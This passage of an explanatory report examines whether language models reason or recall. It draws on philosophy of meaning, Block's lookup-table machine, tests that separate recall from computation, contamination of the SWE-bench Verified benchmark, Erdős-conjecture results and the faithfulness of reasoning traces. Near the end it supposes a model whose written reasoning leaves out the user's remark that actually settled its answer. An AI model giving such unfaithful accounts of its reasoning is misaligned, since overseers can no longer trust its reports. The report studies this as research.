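Someone who had traced a model's whole computation of an answer would learn nothing more about that computation from the training log, because training data can affect the answer only through the weights. Nobody can trace all of this for a large model, so the log is still useful. If it contains a puzzle and its answer 500 times, it is more likely that the model recalled the answer.

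### Swampman

Many philosophers think history matters to a different question, which is whether a system's words mean anything. Their best-known example is a story Donald Davidson told in 1987, which Millikan quotes in *On Swampkinds*. Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp and destroys Davidson, who is standing nearby. By chance, the tree becomes an exact physical replica of him. The replica, Swampman, moves into Davidson's house and seems to write philosophy articles, and nobody can tell the difference. Davidson claims that Swampman nevertheless can't recognise Davidson's friends, because he has never met them, and that he means nothing by the sounds he makes.

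The equivalent for a language model would be a file of random bits that happened to match the weights of a trained model. With 8 billion 16-bit weights, the chance of this is one in $2^{128\ \text{billion}}$, so it will not happen. (An ordinary download is different, because the copy comes from a model that somebody trained.)

Ruth Millikan also ties meaning to history, but through function. On her account, a heart has the function of pumping blood because earlier hearts did so, which helped their owners survive and reproduce. A heart assembled by lightning could pump just as well, but pumping would not be its function. Similarly, an internal state represents something if selection has given it the function of tracking that thing.

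The main reason for a theory of meaning to appeal to history is that representations can be wrong. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) uses the example of a state in a frog's brain that flies usually cause and bees occasionally cause. If the state represented whatever causes it, it would represent "fly or bee" and could never be mistaken. But if it represents flies because past frogs benefited from its tracking flies, then it is in error when a bee triggers it.

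If random bits happened to match a trained model's weights exactly, Davidson would deny that the resulting replica's words mean anything. He might well say the same of the trained model, since it has never met anyone or seen a house. On Millikan's account, the trained model's internal states could have functions, because training kept the changes that lowered the loss, while the untrained replica's states could have none. Neither philosopher has reason to deny that the two models perform the same computation.

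The puzzle raises two questions. The first is whether the model works out its answer in steps, for example by first concluding that Oliver is a knight and then using that to classify Jacob. We could test this by intervening on the internal state that seems to represent Oliver's identity, and the replica would give the same result. The second is whether that state *means* that Oliver is a knight. Even if the two models differ in this respect, no experiment on them could reveal the difference.

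Meaning could differ even between models with the same training data. In an example adapted from Hilary Putnam, people on a distant planet have written the same text as people on Earth, letter for letter, but their "Paris" is a different city. The same training would give the same weights on both planets. If a name refers to whatever is at the start of the chain of people who passed it on, the two models refer to different cities when they use "Paris".

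Many people find it hard to believe that Swampman has no thoughts and treat this as a reason to reject theories like Millikan's. *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* defends the common reply that these are empirical theories of representation, not analyses of our concepts. Biologists would not give up an account of hearts because of what someone would say about a heart made by lightning.

### Do a language model's words mean anything?

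Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, argue that a language model can represent the world without a camera or a body, provided its internal states meet two conditions. First, the states must carry information about the world. They can do this indirectly, for example when the model is trained on text by people who had seen Paris. Second, the states must have a history of selection that gave them the function of carrying this information. Training a model to predict the next token does not obviously provide such a history, since it rewards keeping track of text. According to Millière and Buckner, the argument relies particularly on later training on human preferences, which favours internal states that contribute to factually accurate answers.

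*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a 2026 paper, disputes this second condition. It argues that the states of a model that has only learned to predict text represent which words occur together, and that later training redirects them towards what people *believe*. For example, if everyone who rated a model's answers thought that Sydney was the capital of Australia, they would reward the model for saying so. The paper also argues that a system can be competent at tasks about the world without having representations directed at the world.

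Millière and Buckner describe several philosophers who think that a model can inherit the reference of "Paris" from the people who wrote its training text. Saul Kripke, who developed this view of names, required each speaker to intend to use the name as the previous speaker did, and it is unclear whether a language model can intend anything. Steffen Koch answers that a model's design can take the place of this intention, because its developers built it to continue existing patterns of use. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* rejects Koch's view that reference passes to the model through its training data, and appeals instead to the intentions behind the design. Inheritance is harder to defend when a model draws a picture out of typed characters and invents names for the picture's parts, since nobody has used those names before.

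On other theories, the replica's words would mean the same as the trained model's. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill hold that a concept's meaning comes from its place in a network of other concepts. The phrase "perpetual motion machine", for example, is meaningful although no such machine exists. If the weights determine that network, the model's training history is irrelevant to what its words mean. The difficulty is showing that the statistical relations a model learns are the right kind of relations, and not just an imitation of them.

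In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, Williams (2025) considers the related idea that internal states might represent things by sharing their structure. Such matches are easy to find by accident, so Millière and Buckner add that the model's success has to depend on them. Their clearest example is a small transformer trained on records of the board game Othello. When researchers altered its internal state for one square, its predicted moves changed to ones legal on the altered board. A replica made of random bits would also pass this test.

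A positive answer about meaning would not show that a language model has a mind, understands language or is conscious. Coelho Mollo and Millière write in a summary of their paper that a system can have states that represent things without any of these.

### A machine that has every conversation on file

Two models with identical weights but different training histories perform the same computation. *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (Block, 1981) instead describes a machine that gives the same answers as an intelligent person but computes them differently.

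People can type only a finite number of different conversations in an hour. Block imagines a huge team that lists every such conversation in which one party's replies are sensible, perhaps by working out what his Aunt Bertha would say. The machine stores the list. When a judge types sentence A, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. When the judge types C, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C and types the fourth sentence of one of them.

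Block writes that this machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", even though it can reply sensibly to anything the judge types. He was arguing against the view that intelligence *is* the capacity to give sensible replies to whatever anyone says. One possible machine that has this capacity but lacks intelligence is enough to refute that view. Behaviour therefore does not logically entail intelligence, even if "behaviour" includes the replies the machine would have given to questions nobody asked.

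On Block's view, good replies can still be excellent evidence of intelligence, and an intelligent system does not have to work as people do. He imagines Martians who talk and write as we do but have very different psychological mechanisms, and he thinks it would be crude chauvinism to call them unintelligent.

Block compares his machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other, so that the skill on display is theirs and not his. In a footnote, Block adds that the machine would be just as unintelligent if it had come about by cosmic accident, with no team of authors. It fails because its processing is too simple, not because of its history.

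McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, doubts that we can simply assume a lookup table is unintelligent. If a computer program could model a human mind, another program could in principle convert it automatically into a table, much as programmers speed up software by calculating results in advance. McDermott argues that anyone who grants mental states to the original program should grant them to the table too.

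The two of them disagree about intelligence, but it is easier to say whether the machine reasons in this report's sense, which requires intermediate results. When the machine replies, it only searches its list. All the working out happened earlier, when someone or something filled the table. The fine-tuned models that identified City 50337 may be a partial real-life parallel, if they only retrieved a conclusion already reached during training.

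### Why a language model can't be one big table

Block considers the objection that his machine would be far too large. He roughly estimates that it would need $10^{1500}$ conversations. McDermott finds that a judge limited to 500 characters and mostly common words could still type about $3.3 \times 10^{367}$ different things in a single turn. The volume of the observable universe is only about $2 \times 10^{185}$ cubic Planck lengths, and a Planck length is far smaller than an atom. Block replies that his argument only requires the machine to be logically possible. This is a good reply if the question is what intelligence is, but the size matters a great deal if the question is what an actual model could be doing.

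Take the addition of two ten-digit numbers, allowing zeros at the front. There are $10^{10}$ such numbers, so there are $10^{20}$ ordered pairs. A model with 8 billion weights of 16 bits each holds about $1.3 \times 10^{11}$ bits. Suppose that all of it were a table and that each entry took only one bit. The share of pairs in the table would be

$$\frac{1.3 \times 10^{11}}{10^{20}} = 1.3 \times 10^{-9}$$

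or about one random question in a billion. Even this is generous, because one bit can only record something like whether the sum is odd or even. A complete sum takes about 34 bits, which reduces the coverage to one question in 27 billion. If the model correctly adds 900 of 1,000 pairs that a tester chose at random, it is not looking up whole sums in a table.

The tester needed both the answers and the size of the model to conclude this, but did not have to trace any computation. Block makes a similar point about the philosopher Daniel Dennett's proposal to count sensible replies as intelligence only if the system avoids an explosive growth in the amount of searching. Block answers that this is already a condition on what happens inside the system, so Dennett is accepting Block's main claim.

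The size argument does not apply to small tasks. A complete table for addition modulo 59 would take only about 21,000 bits. Two-islander puzzles are also few enough, at least in their standard wordings, for a large model to store every answer.

Even where a complete table is impossible, a model may be using a much smaller one. The rule that $a + b = b + a$ halves the table for addition. The method children learn at school reduces it to 200 entries, one for each pair of digits with or without a carry. A child recalls the sum of each column and adds any carry to the next, so the method combines recall and calculation. By this report's definition it is also reasoning, because the final answer depends on the carries.

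A model might also use a shortcut that only approximates this method. Suppose it decides whether to carry into a column by checking only whether the two digits in the column to the right add up to at least 10. This gives the correct answer to about 65 per cent of random ten-digit sums. It fails when a carry has to pass through a column that adds up to 9. For 4,444,444,445 + 5,555,555,555, it gives 9,999,999,900 instead of 10,000,000,000. Questions with long chains of carries can distinguish this shortcut from correct addition, but the size argument and a high score on a few random sums can't.

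A table for conversation can be shrunk in similar ways. Block suggests that a smaller table and a bag of tricks might do as well as most people in an hour's conversation. McDermott gives an example. If a judge types "My name is Pradeep" and later asks for the name, a table needs a separate branch for every possible name, whereas a program can store the name and insert it when needed. But he doubts that a short list of tricks would be enough. He thinks anyone who shrank the table to a practical size would have had to solve serious problems in artificial intelligence, and the result would no longer be a trivial machine.

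Millière and Buckner conclude that language models are not literally lookup tables of the kind Block imagined. The models memorise some passages word for word, but they can memorise only a limited amount, and they also produce text that is not in their training data. The more serious sceptical view is that they interpolate, meaning they handle new cases well only when these are similar enough to cases in the training data. Pointing to the number of possible questions does not refute this view.

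### Does "simulated" reasoning count?

Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, argues that language models do not reason, if reasoning means thinking about something logically and systematically. He describes a model as a *Markov kernel*, a rule that gives a probability distribution over the next token for every text up to a certain length. Training does not force the model to treat logically equivalent texts alike. In Højer's view, any logical consistency in the outputs is a regularity the model learned from its training data, and it is not guaranteed to hold outside that data.

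He proposes two ways to measure this consistency:

$$V\big(\kappa(\cdot \mid x),\ \kappa(\cdot \mid t(x))\big) \le \varepsilon_T \qquad\qquad \kappa(y \mid x) \ge 1 - \delta_r$$

In the first, $t$ is a change to the text $x$ that preserves its logic, such as renaming Oliver and Jacob, and $V$ is the amount of probability that shifts from some tokens to others. If the model gives "knave" a probability of 0.95 before the change and 0.80 after it, and "knight" has the rest each time, then $V$ is 0.15. In the second, $y$ is a conclusion that follows from $x$ by a logical rule $r$, and $\delta_r$ is how far the model may fall short of certainty about $y$. For a perfectly consistent model, both $\varepsilon_T$ and $\delta_r$ are zero.

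These measures could also be zero for a complete lookup table with the right entries, so they don't test whether a model works anything out. Højer himself writes that they would only show how stable the kernel is. The Markov description has the same limitation because, although accurate, it covers only the relation between inputs and outputs. A program that solved each puzzle by formal logic and then printed the answer would also be a Markov kernel, if it accepted only texts up to a fixed length.

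His other argument is about training, but different training histories could in principle produce identical weights. Suppose a team of logicians wrote a model's weights by hand to enforce the rules of logic, and ended up with exactly the weights that ordinary training produces. Their model would show the same consistency and make the same mistakes as the trained one. If only the logicians' model reasons, then reasoning depends on more than the present computation. Otherwise, the training objective is only evidence about what the weights do. That evidence is relevant, since a procedure that never rewards consistency as such may well produce lapses, and Højer cites several studies that found them. But Millière and Buckner warn against the "redescription fallacy", the inference that because developers trained a model to predict tokens, it can do nothing else. For example, the networks that learned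 modular addition were trained only to lower a loss, yet they learned different geometric methods.

Kempt and Lavie (2026) defend the opposite conclusion in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, though not as a direct reply to Højer. They discuss models trained to write reasoning traces. These models learn to imitate a person thinking aloud, and can use what they have written to try another approach or correct a mistake. Kempt and Lavie think this imitation is itself a form of reasoning, because it solves problems and produces new information. They compare the models to people who use a rule of thumb successfully without grasping the principle behind it. They concede that the models lack understanding and common sense, and that this makes the models' reasoning brittle.

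Block's machine is a problem for Kempt and Lavie's claim that reasoning "can, in fact, be purely behavioral", because a large enough table of worked solutions would show all the right behaviour. They could exclude such a table because their definition also requires a system to solve problems through its own intellectual capacity. But whether a capacity is the system's own depends on how the system produces its answers, so the definition would no longer be purely behavioural. Their better argument is that the model uses its earlier steps to produce later ones. This is a claim about the computation, and it could be false of a particular model or answer.

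Much of the disagreement comes from different definitions of reasoning. Højer's requires logical and systematic thinking, while Kempt and Lavie's mainly requires solving problems. Both sides accept that language models often succeed and that they make mistakes no careful reasoner would make. Some philosophers require more. Paul Boghossian, for example, holds that a reasoner must take the premises to support the conclusion, which a language model can do only if it has something like beliefs.

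Millière and Buckner also discuss the philosopher Nicholas Shea's distinction between two kinds of computational steps, which researchers can investigate inside a model. Some steps depend on particular content, as when a model continues "Curiosity killed the" with "cat". Others apply in the same way to any content, like the rule that takes us from "if P then Q" and "P" to "Q". Researchers have found steps of the second kind in a transformer they trained to follow chains of variables in simple programs. The transformer first learned shallow rules tied to particular content and later developed a general method. One study found that models trained on ordinary text can also form a general circuit for syllogisms, but that knowledge stored elsewhere in the model can override it when the logical conclusion conflicts with what the model has learned about the world.

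## Behavioural tests that separate recall from computation

Finding a circuit for syllogisms requires access to a model's weights. Someone who can only ask the model questions needs ones that it would answer differently depending on whether it recalls answers or works them out. The model would get a familiar puzzle right either way, but a stored answer will usually be wrong for an altered version.

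Suppose, purely for illustration, that a model relying on recall solves 30 per cent of altered problems, because the old answer sometimes still fits, and that a model that works out its answers solves 90 per cent. The model under test solves eight out of ten. If the ten results are independent, the likelihood ratio in favour of working out is

$$\frac{\binom{10}{8}\,0.9^8 \times 0.1^2}{\binom{10}{8}\,0.3^8 \times 0.7^2} = \frac{3^8}{7^2} = \frac{6561}{49} \approx 134$$

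Each success multiplies the ratio by 3, and each failure divides it by 7. Someone who initially thought the two hypotheses equally likely should now be more than 99 per cent sure that the model works out its answers, provided these are the only two possibilities.

A third hypothesis is that the model uses a shortcut, some rule of thumb that gives the right answer to 80 per cent of the same problems. A score of eight out of ten is about 1.6 times as probable if the model uses the shortcut as it is if the model works the answers out. If all three hypotheses started out equally likely, the probability is now 61 per cent for the shortcut, 39 per cent for working out and 0.3 per cent for recall. The result is still strong evidence against recall, but it's no longer good evidence that the model works anything out.

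The tester can choose problems on which the shortcut usually fails. If the shortcut solves only 20 per cent of them, a score of eight out of ten favours the explanation that the model worked out the answers over the explanation that it used the shortcut by about 2,600 to 1. This only helps if the tester has thought of the shortcut.

The assumed percentages matter as much as the score. If the altered problems closely resemble others in the training data, a model relying on recall might solve 70 per cent of them, and a score of eight out of ten would then slightly favour recall. The result also depends on the problems being independent. If all ten are really one puzzle with different names, a model will tend to get all of them right or all of them wrong, so success would raise the odds of computation by little more than a factor of 3.

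### A shortcut that looks like logic

Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025) argue in *Position* that *base models*, which are trained to continue text but not to follow instructions, can reach valid conclusions as by-products of simple word patterns. One such pattern comes from a circuit that earlier researchers found in a language model. The circuit collects the names in a sentence, drops any repeated name, and outputs the one that is left.

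A procedure that picks whichever term has occurred only once does not use logic, but it can still produce valid conclusions. In "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are", A and B each occur twice and C occurs once, so the procedure gives C, which is the valid conclusion. Even with a thousand arguments of this form, a tester could not tell the procedure from logical reasoning. One argument of another form would be more useful. For "All cats are animals. All dogs are animals. Therefore, all cats are", the procedure gives "dogs", which does not follow from the premises.

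A base model's wrong answers can also be misleading. Textbooks sometimes print a wrong answer on purpose and then explain the mistake, and Chan and colleagues found such passages in a collection of training text. A base model that gives a wrong answer may be predicting such a passage. In the calculation above, each failure cut the odds that the model was working out the answer by a factor of 7, because we assumed that a model able to find the answer would give it nine times out of ten. That assumption is doubtful for base models but more reasonable for chat assistants, whose developers have trained them further to answer correctly.

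### Altered rules and altered details

Some tests change the rules of a familiar task. In base nine, for example, the digits run from 0 to 8 and "10" means nine. This makes 25 + 36 equal 62, because five plus six is one nine and two ones. A model that adds in base ten will answer 61.

*Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) is an early study of this type. According to *A Survey of Reasoning with Foundation Models* (2023), it covered 11 tasks and tested GPT-4, Claude and PaLM-2, which are now several generations old. The researchers also checked whether the models had understood the new rule. For base nine, such a check could ask which number comes after 18 (the answer is 20). Even where the models passed this check, they did substantially worse under the altered rules, but in most cases they still did better than guessing.

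The drop is weak evidence that the models were recalling their answers under the ordinary rules. A model could have a good method for adding in base ten that doesn't work in base nine. It must have some method for long sums, because a table of all the answers would not fit in its weights. Altered rules mainly test how general the method is. The survey likewise describes the results as a sign of narrow procedures that do not transfer easily between tasks.

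Other tests keep the rules and change the details, as *GSM-Symbolic* (2024) does with school word problems. Suppose Ann buys 3 boxes of 12 eggs and 5 eggs break, leaving 31 whole eggs. If the problem is changed to 4 boxes of 18 with 7 broken, a model that recalls "31" will be wrong. But a model that always multiplies the first two numbers and subtracts the third will still get the right answer, 65. Changing the original problem so that 5 eggs are brown instead of broken catches this shortcut, because it still gives 31 when Ann now has 36 whole eggs.

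Newer models are still sensitive to such changes, to varying degrees, as in the puzzle and riddle tests at the start of this report. In *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding*, Porada (2025) studied how well models identify words that refer to the same person or thing, such as a name and a pronoun. The models did well on standard tests but often failed after slight changes to the context that he would not expect to trouble a person.

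Porada also found that different tests of this skill rank the same models differently, partly because the tests define the task differently. A model may therefore score lower on an altered version because that version measures something else or is harder for everyone. Testing people on both versions helps show whether the new one is harder. Testing a model that has never trained on the originals would be better still, but such a model is hard to find for well-known puzzles.

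A test can also remove information needed to solve a problem. A model that works out its answers should then fail, so a correct answer is evidence of recall or of a lucky guess. The experiments with incomplete Linguistics Olympiad puzzles left out such information deliberately, and a popular coding benchmark did so by accident.

### Contaminated coding tests

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real problems from 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives a description of each problem and the code from before programmers fixed it, and has to change the code so that it passes a set of hidden tests. The original fixes are public, and many developers train their models on code from these projects. When training data include a benchmark's problems or answers, researchers call the benchmark *contaminated*.

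OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the benchmark's problems that o3, an older model, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of the problems, usually hidden tests that required something the description did not mention. For example, one test looks for a function called `get_annotation`, so it rejects a correct fix that gives the function another name.

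That makes about 82 flawed problems out of 500. If models could pass those only with inside information, the highest possible score without it would be 83.6 per cent. The best models had already reached 80.9 per cent.

If a problem is flawed because its tests require something the description doesn't specify, solving it is evidence of recall. Suppose, using invented figures, that a model passes 2 per cent of the time when it works out a good solution itself and 60 per cent of the time when it remembers the original fix. A pass is then 30 times as likely with recall as without it. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that its staff considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a setting called `edit_only`, which the description did not explicitly ask for. The model's reasoning trace included a note that the setting might have been added around version 4.1 of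 the software, which is correct.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 spend up to 15 turns on each problem trying to get three other models, GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, to reproduce it from memory. Each model could do so for some problems. Gemini reproduced details of a problem's description and the exact correction when given only the problem's identification number. Claude reproduced a programmer's comment word for word.

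Some of these examples are stronger evidence than others. GPT-5.2 was given the hint that a login function "shouldn't make a database query when username is None". Almost any programmer would then make the function stop when the username is missing. GPT-5.2 also made it stop when the *password* is missing, as the original fix does, which is stronger evidence of recall because the hint didn't mention passwords. GPT-5 had access to the original fixes and might have revealed part of them, so OpenAI used another model to check for this.

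The audit shows that the models could recall some of the fixes, but not how often they did so while solving problems or whether they would have failed without that information. No one can therefore divide the 80.9 per cent into a share due to memory and a share due to skill. OpenAI did find that models were more likely to succeed on problems they had seen in training, and it stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

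OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, for which none of the models could reproduce a complete fix. But after a later audit, OpenAI estimated that about 30 per cent of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken too.

### Problems that nobody had solved

A model can't recall a solution that nobody has found. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom) describes a benchmark of 68 conjectures, most of them posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, that Epoch AI released in September 2026. All 68 were still open that August. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, chose the conjectures he considered most interesting and difficult. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language for proofs, so that a computer can check the result.

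Earlier successes of AI in mathematics were hard to interpret because companies announced the problems their models had solved but not those the models had tried and failed to solve. Epoch AI gave five models one attempt at each of a set of conjectures, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours and no human help. GPT-6 Astra resolved two conjectures, while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 resolved none.

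Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports these scores separately from less systematic attempts with Astra, many of which had larger budgets.

| | Fixed-budget run | All attempts with Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts at each conjecture | One | Varied |
| Limit per attempt | $300 | Varied |
| Conjectures resolved | 2 of 68 | 5 of 68 |
| Total cost | About $20,000 | Over $220,000 |

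In the fixed-budget run, Astra also disproved a third conjecture, but this cost $405 at the model's actual prices, so Epoch AI counted it only in the right-hand column. Two of the five conjectures were disproved in only one of three attempts.

Two successes out of 68 are stronger evidence against recall than the low rate suggests. If Astra could only repeat solutions from its training data, the probability of even one valid proof would be close to zero. A single success is therefore enough to reject that hypothesis for that conjecture, regardless of the 66 failures. The failures are much weaker evidence about ability, because a model may find a correct argument and run out of money while translating it into Lean. In May 2026, an OpenAI model refuted a conjecture that Erdős had made in 1946, as described in Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*. The Lean translation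 of its 18-page argument took up 1.2 million lines.

One of the two conjectures that Astra resolved within the budget concerns a set of $n$ whole numbers and how many different primes divide at least one sum of two different numbers in the set. For {1, 2, 4}, the sums are 3, 5 and 6, and the primes are 2, 3 and 5. Erdős and Pál Turán proved that the count grows at least as fast as the logarithm of $n$, and Erdős later asked whether it must grow faster. Astra proved that it grows at least as fast as $\sqrt{n}$.

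Astra resolved this conjecture in all four of its attempts. After a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom believe that the four proofs contain three distinct arguments, which give different rates of growth. This is further evidence that Astra had not memorised a proof, since a model that had would probably have produced the same argument each time.

None of this rules out the reuse of known methods. Mathematicians often solve open problems by combining existing techniques in a new way, and a famous problem can turn out to need only a small change to a method that everybody knew. Astra's proof of the Erdős–Sós conjecture, which dates from 1962, is a short counting argument. Adamczewski and Bloom write that it can take experts considerable time to separate a new idea from a repackaging of old ones, and that mathematicians have yet to digest these proofs properly. The model also had an offline library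 of 476,000 mathematics papers, so it could look up methods as well as recall them. (In a similar test on other open conjectures, access to the library made no difference to the scores.)

Ruis and colleagues drew a similar distinction between answers and procedures in school mathematics. A person who solves a new problem with textbook methods has still worked out the solution. But we can't tell from the proof alone how much of the argument the model had to find for itself.

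Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's web page, reports that by 29 October people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, many of them in a large release of proofs by OpenAI. Published solutions will get into the training data of later models, so Epoch AI plans to leave out problems solved before a model's cut-off date. So far, the latest published cut-off of any model it has tested is June 2026, before any of the problems were solved. A developer could have trained a model on private solutions, which a published cut-off would not reveal, but there is no evidence that this happened here.

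Another project, First Proof, uses problems that mathematicians had solved in their own research but never published. Each problem is certain to have a solution, which makes failures easier to interpret. The second round tested four AI systems, and expert referees gave at least one passing grade on seven of the ten problems.

### What a model learns next

These tests all use the answers a model already gives. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, instead trained a model a little further and studied how it generalised.

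They trained a transformer with 109 million weights on simulated planetary orbits from 10 million solar systems. It predicted positions in new solar systems almost perfectly, with an $R^2$ above 0.9999 (a score of 1 would mean no error at all). Since these systems were new, the model wasn't repeating stored orbits. One might suppose that it had learned Newton's law of gravitation, by which the force between a planet and the sun is proportional to

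$$\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the two masses and $r$ is the distance between them.

The researchers fine-tuned the model to output the force on a planet. If its predictions had relied on forces, it should have learned this from few examples, but it did poorly. They then searched for the formula that best fit the forces it predicted in each of five samples of solar systems, and found five different nonsensical formulas. One was $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which does not depend on distance. The same search found Newton's law every time for a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

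Vafa and colleagues applied the same idea to a much simpler case, in which a marker on a line of five positions moves left, moves right or stays where it is. From the first position, "right, left, right" and "right, stay, stay" both end at the second. The researchers gave each position a random label, 0 or 1, fine-tuned each model on a few labelled sequences, and checked whether it gave the same label to sequences that end in the same place. A transformer scored 0.48 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, even though its top choice of next move had always been legal. An LSTM, an older type of network, scored 0.78. Scores were higher on shorter lines.

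In the board game Othello, models tended to treat two different boards alike if both allowed the same next moves. One model that had to reconstruct the board often got some squares wrong but still got the set of legal moves right. These results can be consistent with the earlier finding that changing an Othello model's internal state for one square changes its moves accordingly, because a model may use information about the board to choose legal moves without using all of it when learning a new task.

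The same gap limits what the orbit experiment can show. The model might calculate forces even if fine-tuning fails to use that calculation. The failure is evidence that the model doesn't use Newton's method, but it doesn't identify the method the model used instead.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, offer an explanation. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and treated every interval as a separate token, so the model started training with no information about which intervals were neighbours. Its internal map of space was still poor after training. Liu and colleagues used ordinary coordinates, added noise during training to make the predictions more stable, and then varied how many past positions the model could use.

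Two positions are enough for Newton's method. If $\mathbf{r}_t$ is the planet's position at step $t$ and $\Delta t$ is the time between steps, then

$$\mathbf{r}_{t+1} \approx 2\mathbf{r}_t - \mathbf{r}_{t-1} - (\Delta t)^2\,\frac{GM\,\mathbf{r}_t}{\lVert \mathbf{r}_t \rVert^3}$$

where $GM$ sets the strength of the sun's gravity. Take $GM = 1$, $\Delta t = 0.2$, and a planet on a circular orbit that is now at (1, 0) and was previously at (0.9801, −0.1987). The formula puts it next at (0.9799, 0.1987), and the true position is (0.9801, 0.1987). A model that can use many past positions has another option. As Johannes Kepler discovered before Newton, planets move in ellipses, so the model can fit an ellipse to the past positions and continue along it.

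A probe could read the force almost perfectly from the internal state of a model given two past positions ($R^2$ of about 0.999), and the shape of the ellipse less well (about 0.9). For a model given a hundred positions, the probe read the shape better than the force. This second model also predicted orbits more accurately, so the better predictor was not the one that had learned the deeper law.

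This evidence comes only from probes, but it illustrates well the problem that a third hypothesis poses. Accurate predictions for new solar systems rule out stored orbits, but they could come from either Newton's method or Kepler's ellipses.

### Errors and problem size

Wrong answers can be more informative than right ones, because different methods tend to fail in different cases. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) used a game with four buttons. One button shows red 90 per cent of the time, and the others show red half the time. The player tries the buttons for 2 to 15 rounds and then says which one is different.

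Each red multiplies the odds that a button is the special one, compared with an untried button, by 0.9/0.5, or 1.8. Each green multiplies them by 0.1/0.5, or 0.2. After two reds and one green, the odds are 1.8 × 1.8 × 0.2, or about 0.65, so an untried button is a better choice. A player who picks the button with the most reds will get this wrong.

The order of the results should make no difference. But a player who gives too much weight to recent rounds will tend to favour the button after green, red, red and reject it after red, red, green. A player who gives too much weight to early rounds will tend to do the opposite. Guiomar and colleagues fitted a model with adjustable forgetfulness, stubbornness and other biases to the choices of 46 people and many language models. The fits describe behaviour and suggest what to look for inside a language model. The researchers warn that similar behaviour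 may not show that people and language models use the same computation.

A player that ignores the evidence does no better after 15 rounds of the game than after 2. Between those lengths, models that wrote out extended reasoning improved by 40 percentage points on average, so that group must have been using the additional evidence in some way. Models that answered immediately improved by only about 3 points, so most of them made little use of it.

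For problems with a fixed answer, a decline in accuracy as problems get longer can help show whether a model computes or recalls the answer. If a model works through the steps, gets each one right 98 per cent of the time and never corrects a mistake, it should solve about 82 per cent of ten-step problems and 36 per cent of fifty-step problems. If it recalls answers, its accuracy should depend on how often a problem appeared in training and not on the number of steps. But long problems are usually also rare, so accuracy should decline with length in either case. Separating the two explanations would require comparing common and rare problems that need the same number of steps.

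### Rivals that survive the tests

The ratio of 134 to 1 compared a model that only recalls answers with one that only works them out, but a model may do both. Under the same assumed percentages, a model that does each half the time would solve 60 per cent of altered problems. A score of eight out of ten is only 1.6 times as likely from a model that always works out its answers as from this mixed model. A ten-problem test can therefore rule out pure recall but gives very little information about how much the model still relies on memory.

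Behavioural tests can also rule out a specific shortcut if it would cause a mistake that the model does not make. They can't rule out the vaguer claim that the model uses *some* shortcut, because that claim predicts no particular error. As a model passes more varied tests, any remaining shortcut has to work on more cases. Eventually it may differ from a general method only on problems that nobody has tried, which would matter little to most users but a great deal to someone who relies on the model in an unfamiliar situation.

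Even testing a model on every possible question would not rule out some competing explanations of how it gets its answers. For example, the two methods of adding modulo 59 give the same answers, so someone who sees only the model's chosen answers can't tell which method it uses.

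## What written reasoning shows

Many current models write a reasoning trace before they answer, so a tester can examine the trace as well as the answer. Given the puzzle about Oliver and Jacob, a model might write that Oliver must be a knight and that Jacob is therefore a knave. The trace then becomes part of the input the model uses to produce its answer.

Someone who treats the trace as evidence may be relying on any of three claims:

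1. Writing the trace makes a correct answer more likely.
2. The content of the trace causes the answer, so different content could have led to a different answer.
3. The trace is *faithful*, meaning that it correctly reports what determined the answer.

The content of a reasoning trace can cause the model's answer even when the trace isn't faithful. Suppose the user mentions that a friend thinks Jacob is a knave. The model might settle on "knave" because of that remark, write a logical argument for it, and then copy the word from the end of the argument. The argument's content caused the answer, but the trace is unfaithful because it leaves out the friend's opinion.

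There is good evidence that writing out steps helps models answer correctly. Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026) found in *Thinking Inertia* that models often still write out steps when their thinking mode is switched off. DeepSeek-V4-Flash did so in 99.9 per cent of its answers to open-ended questions. When the researchers strictly told five models to give only the answer, the models obeyed about 40 per cent of the time, and their average accuracy on open-ended questions fell by about 15 percentage points. Accuracy changed little on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions.

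But writing might help because a longer text lets the model do more computation, even if the text is meaningless. The model runs its whole computation again for every token, and later positions can use the internal states of earlier ones.

### Dots in place of steps

Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) tested this in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* by replacing written steps with a row of dots. They trained a small transformer, with four layers and 34 million weights, from scratch on a problem called 3SUM. The model must decide whether any three digit strings in a list add up to a multiple of 10 in every digit position. In the list 05, 75, 22, 13, the last three do, because 7 + 2 + 1 and 5 + 2 + 3 both equal 10.

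With 12 strings of three digits each, the model got 100 per cent of answers right when it had dots between the question and the answer. Models that had to answer immediately got 66 per cent right, even though they had gone through the training data five times as often. Pfau and colleagues describe 66 per cent as near random.

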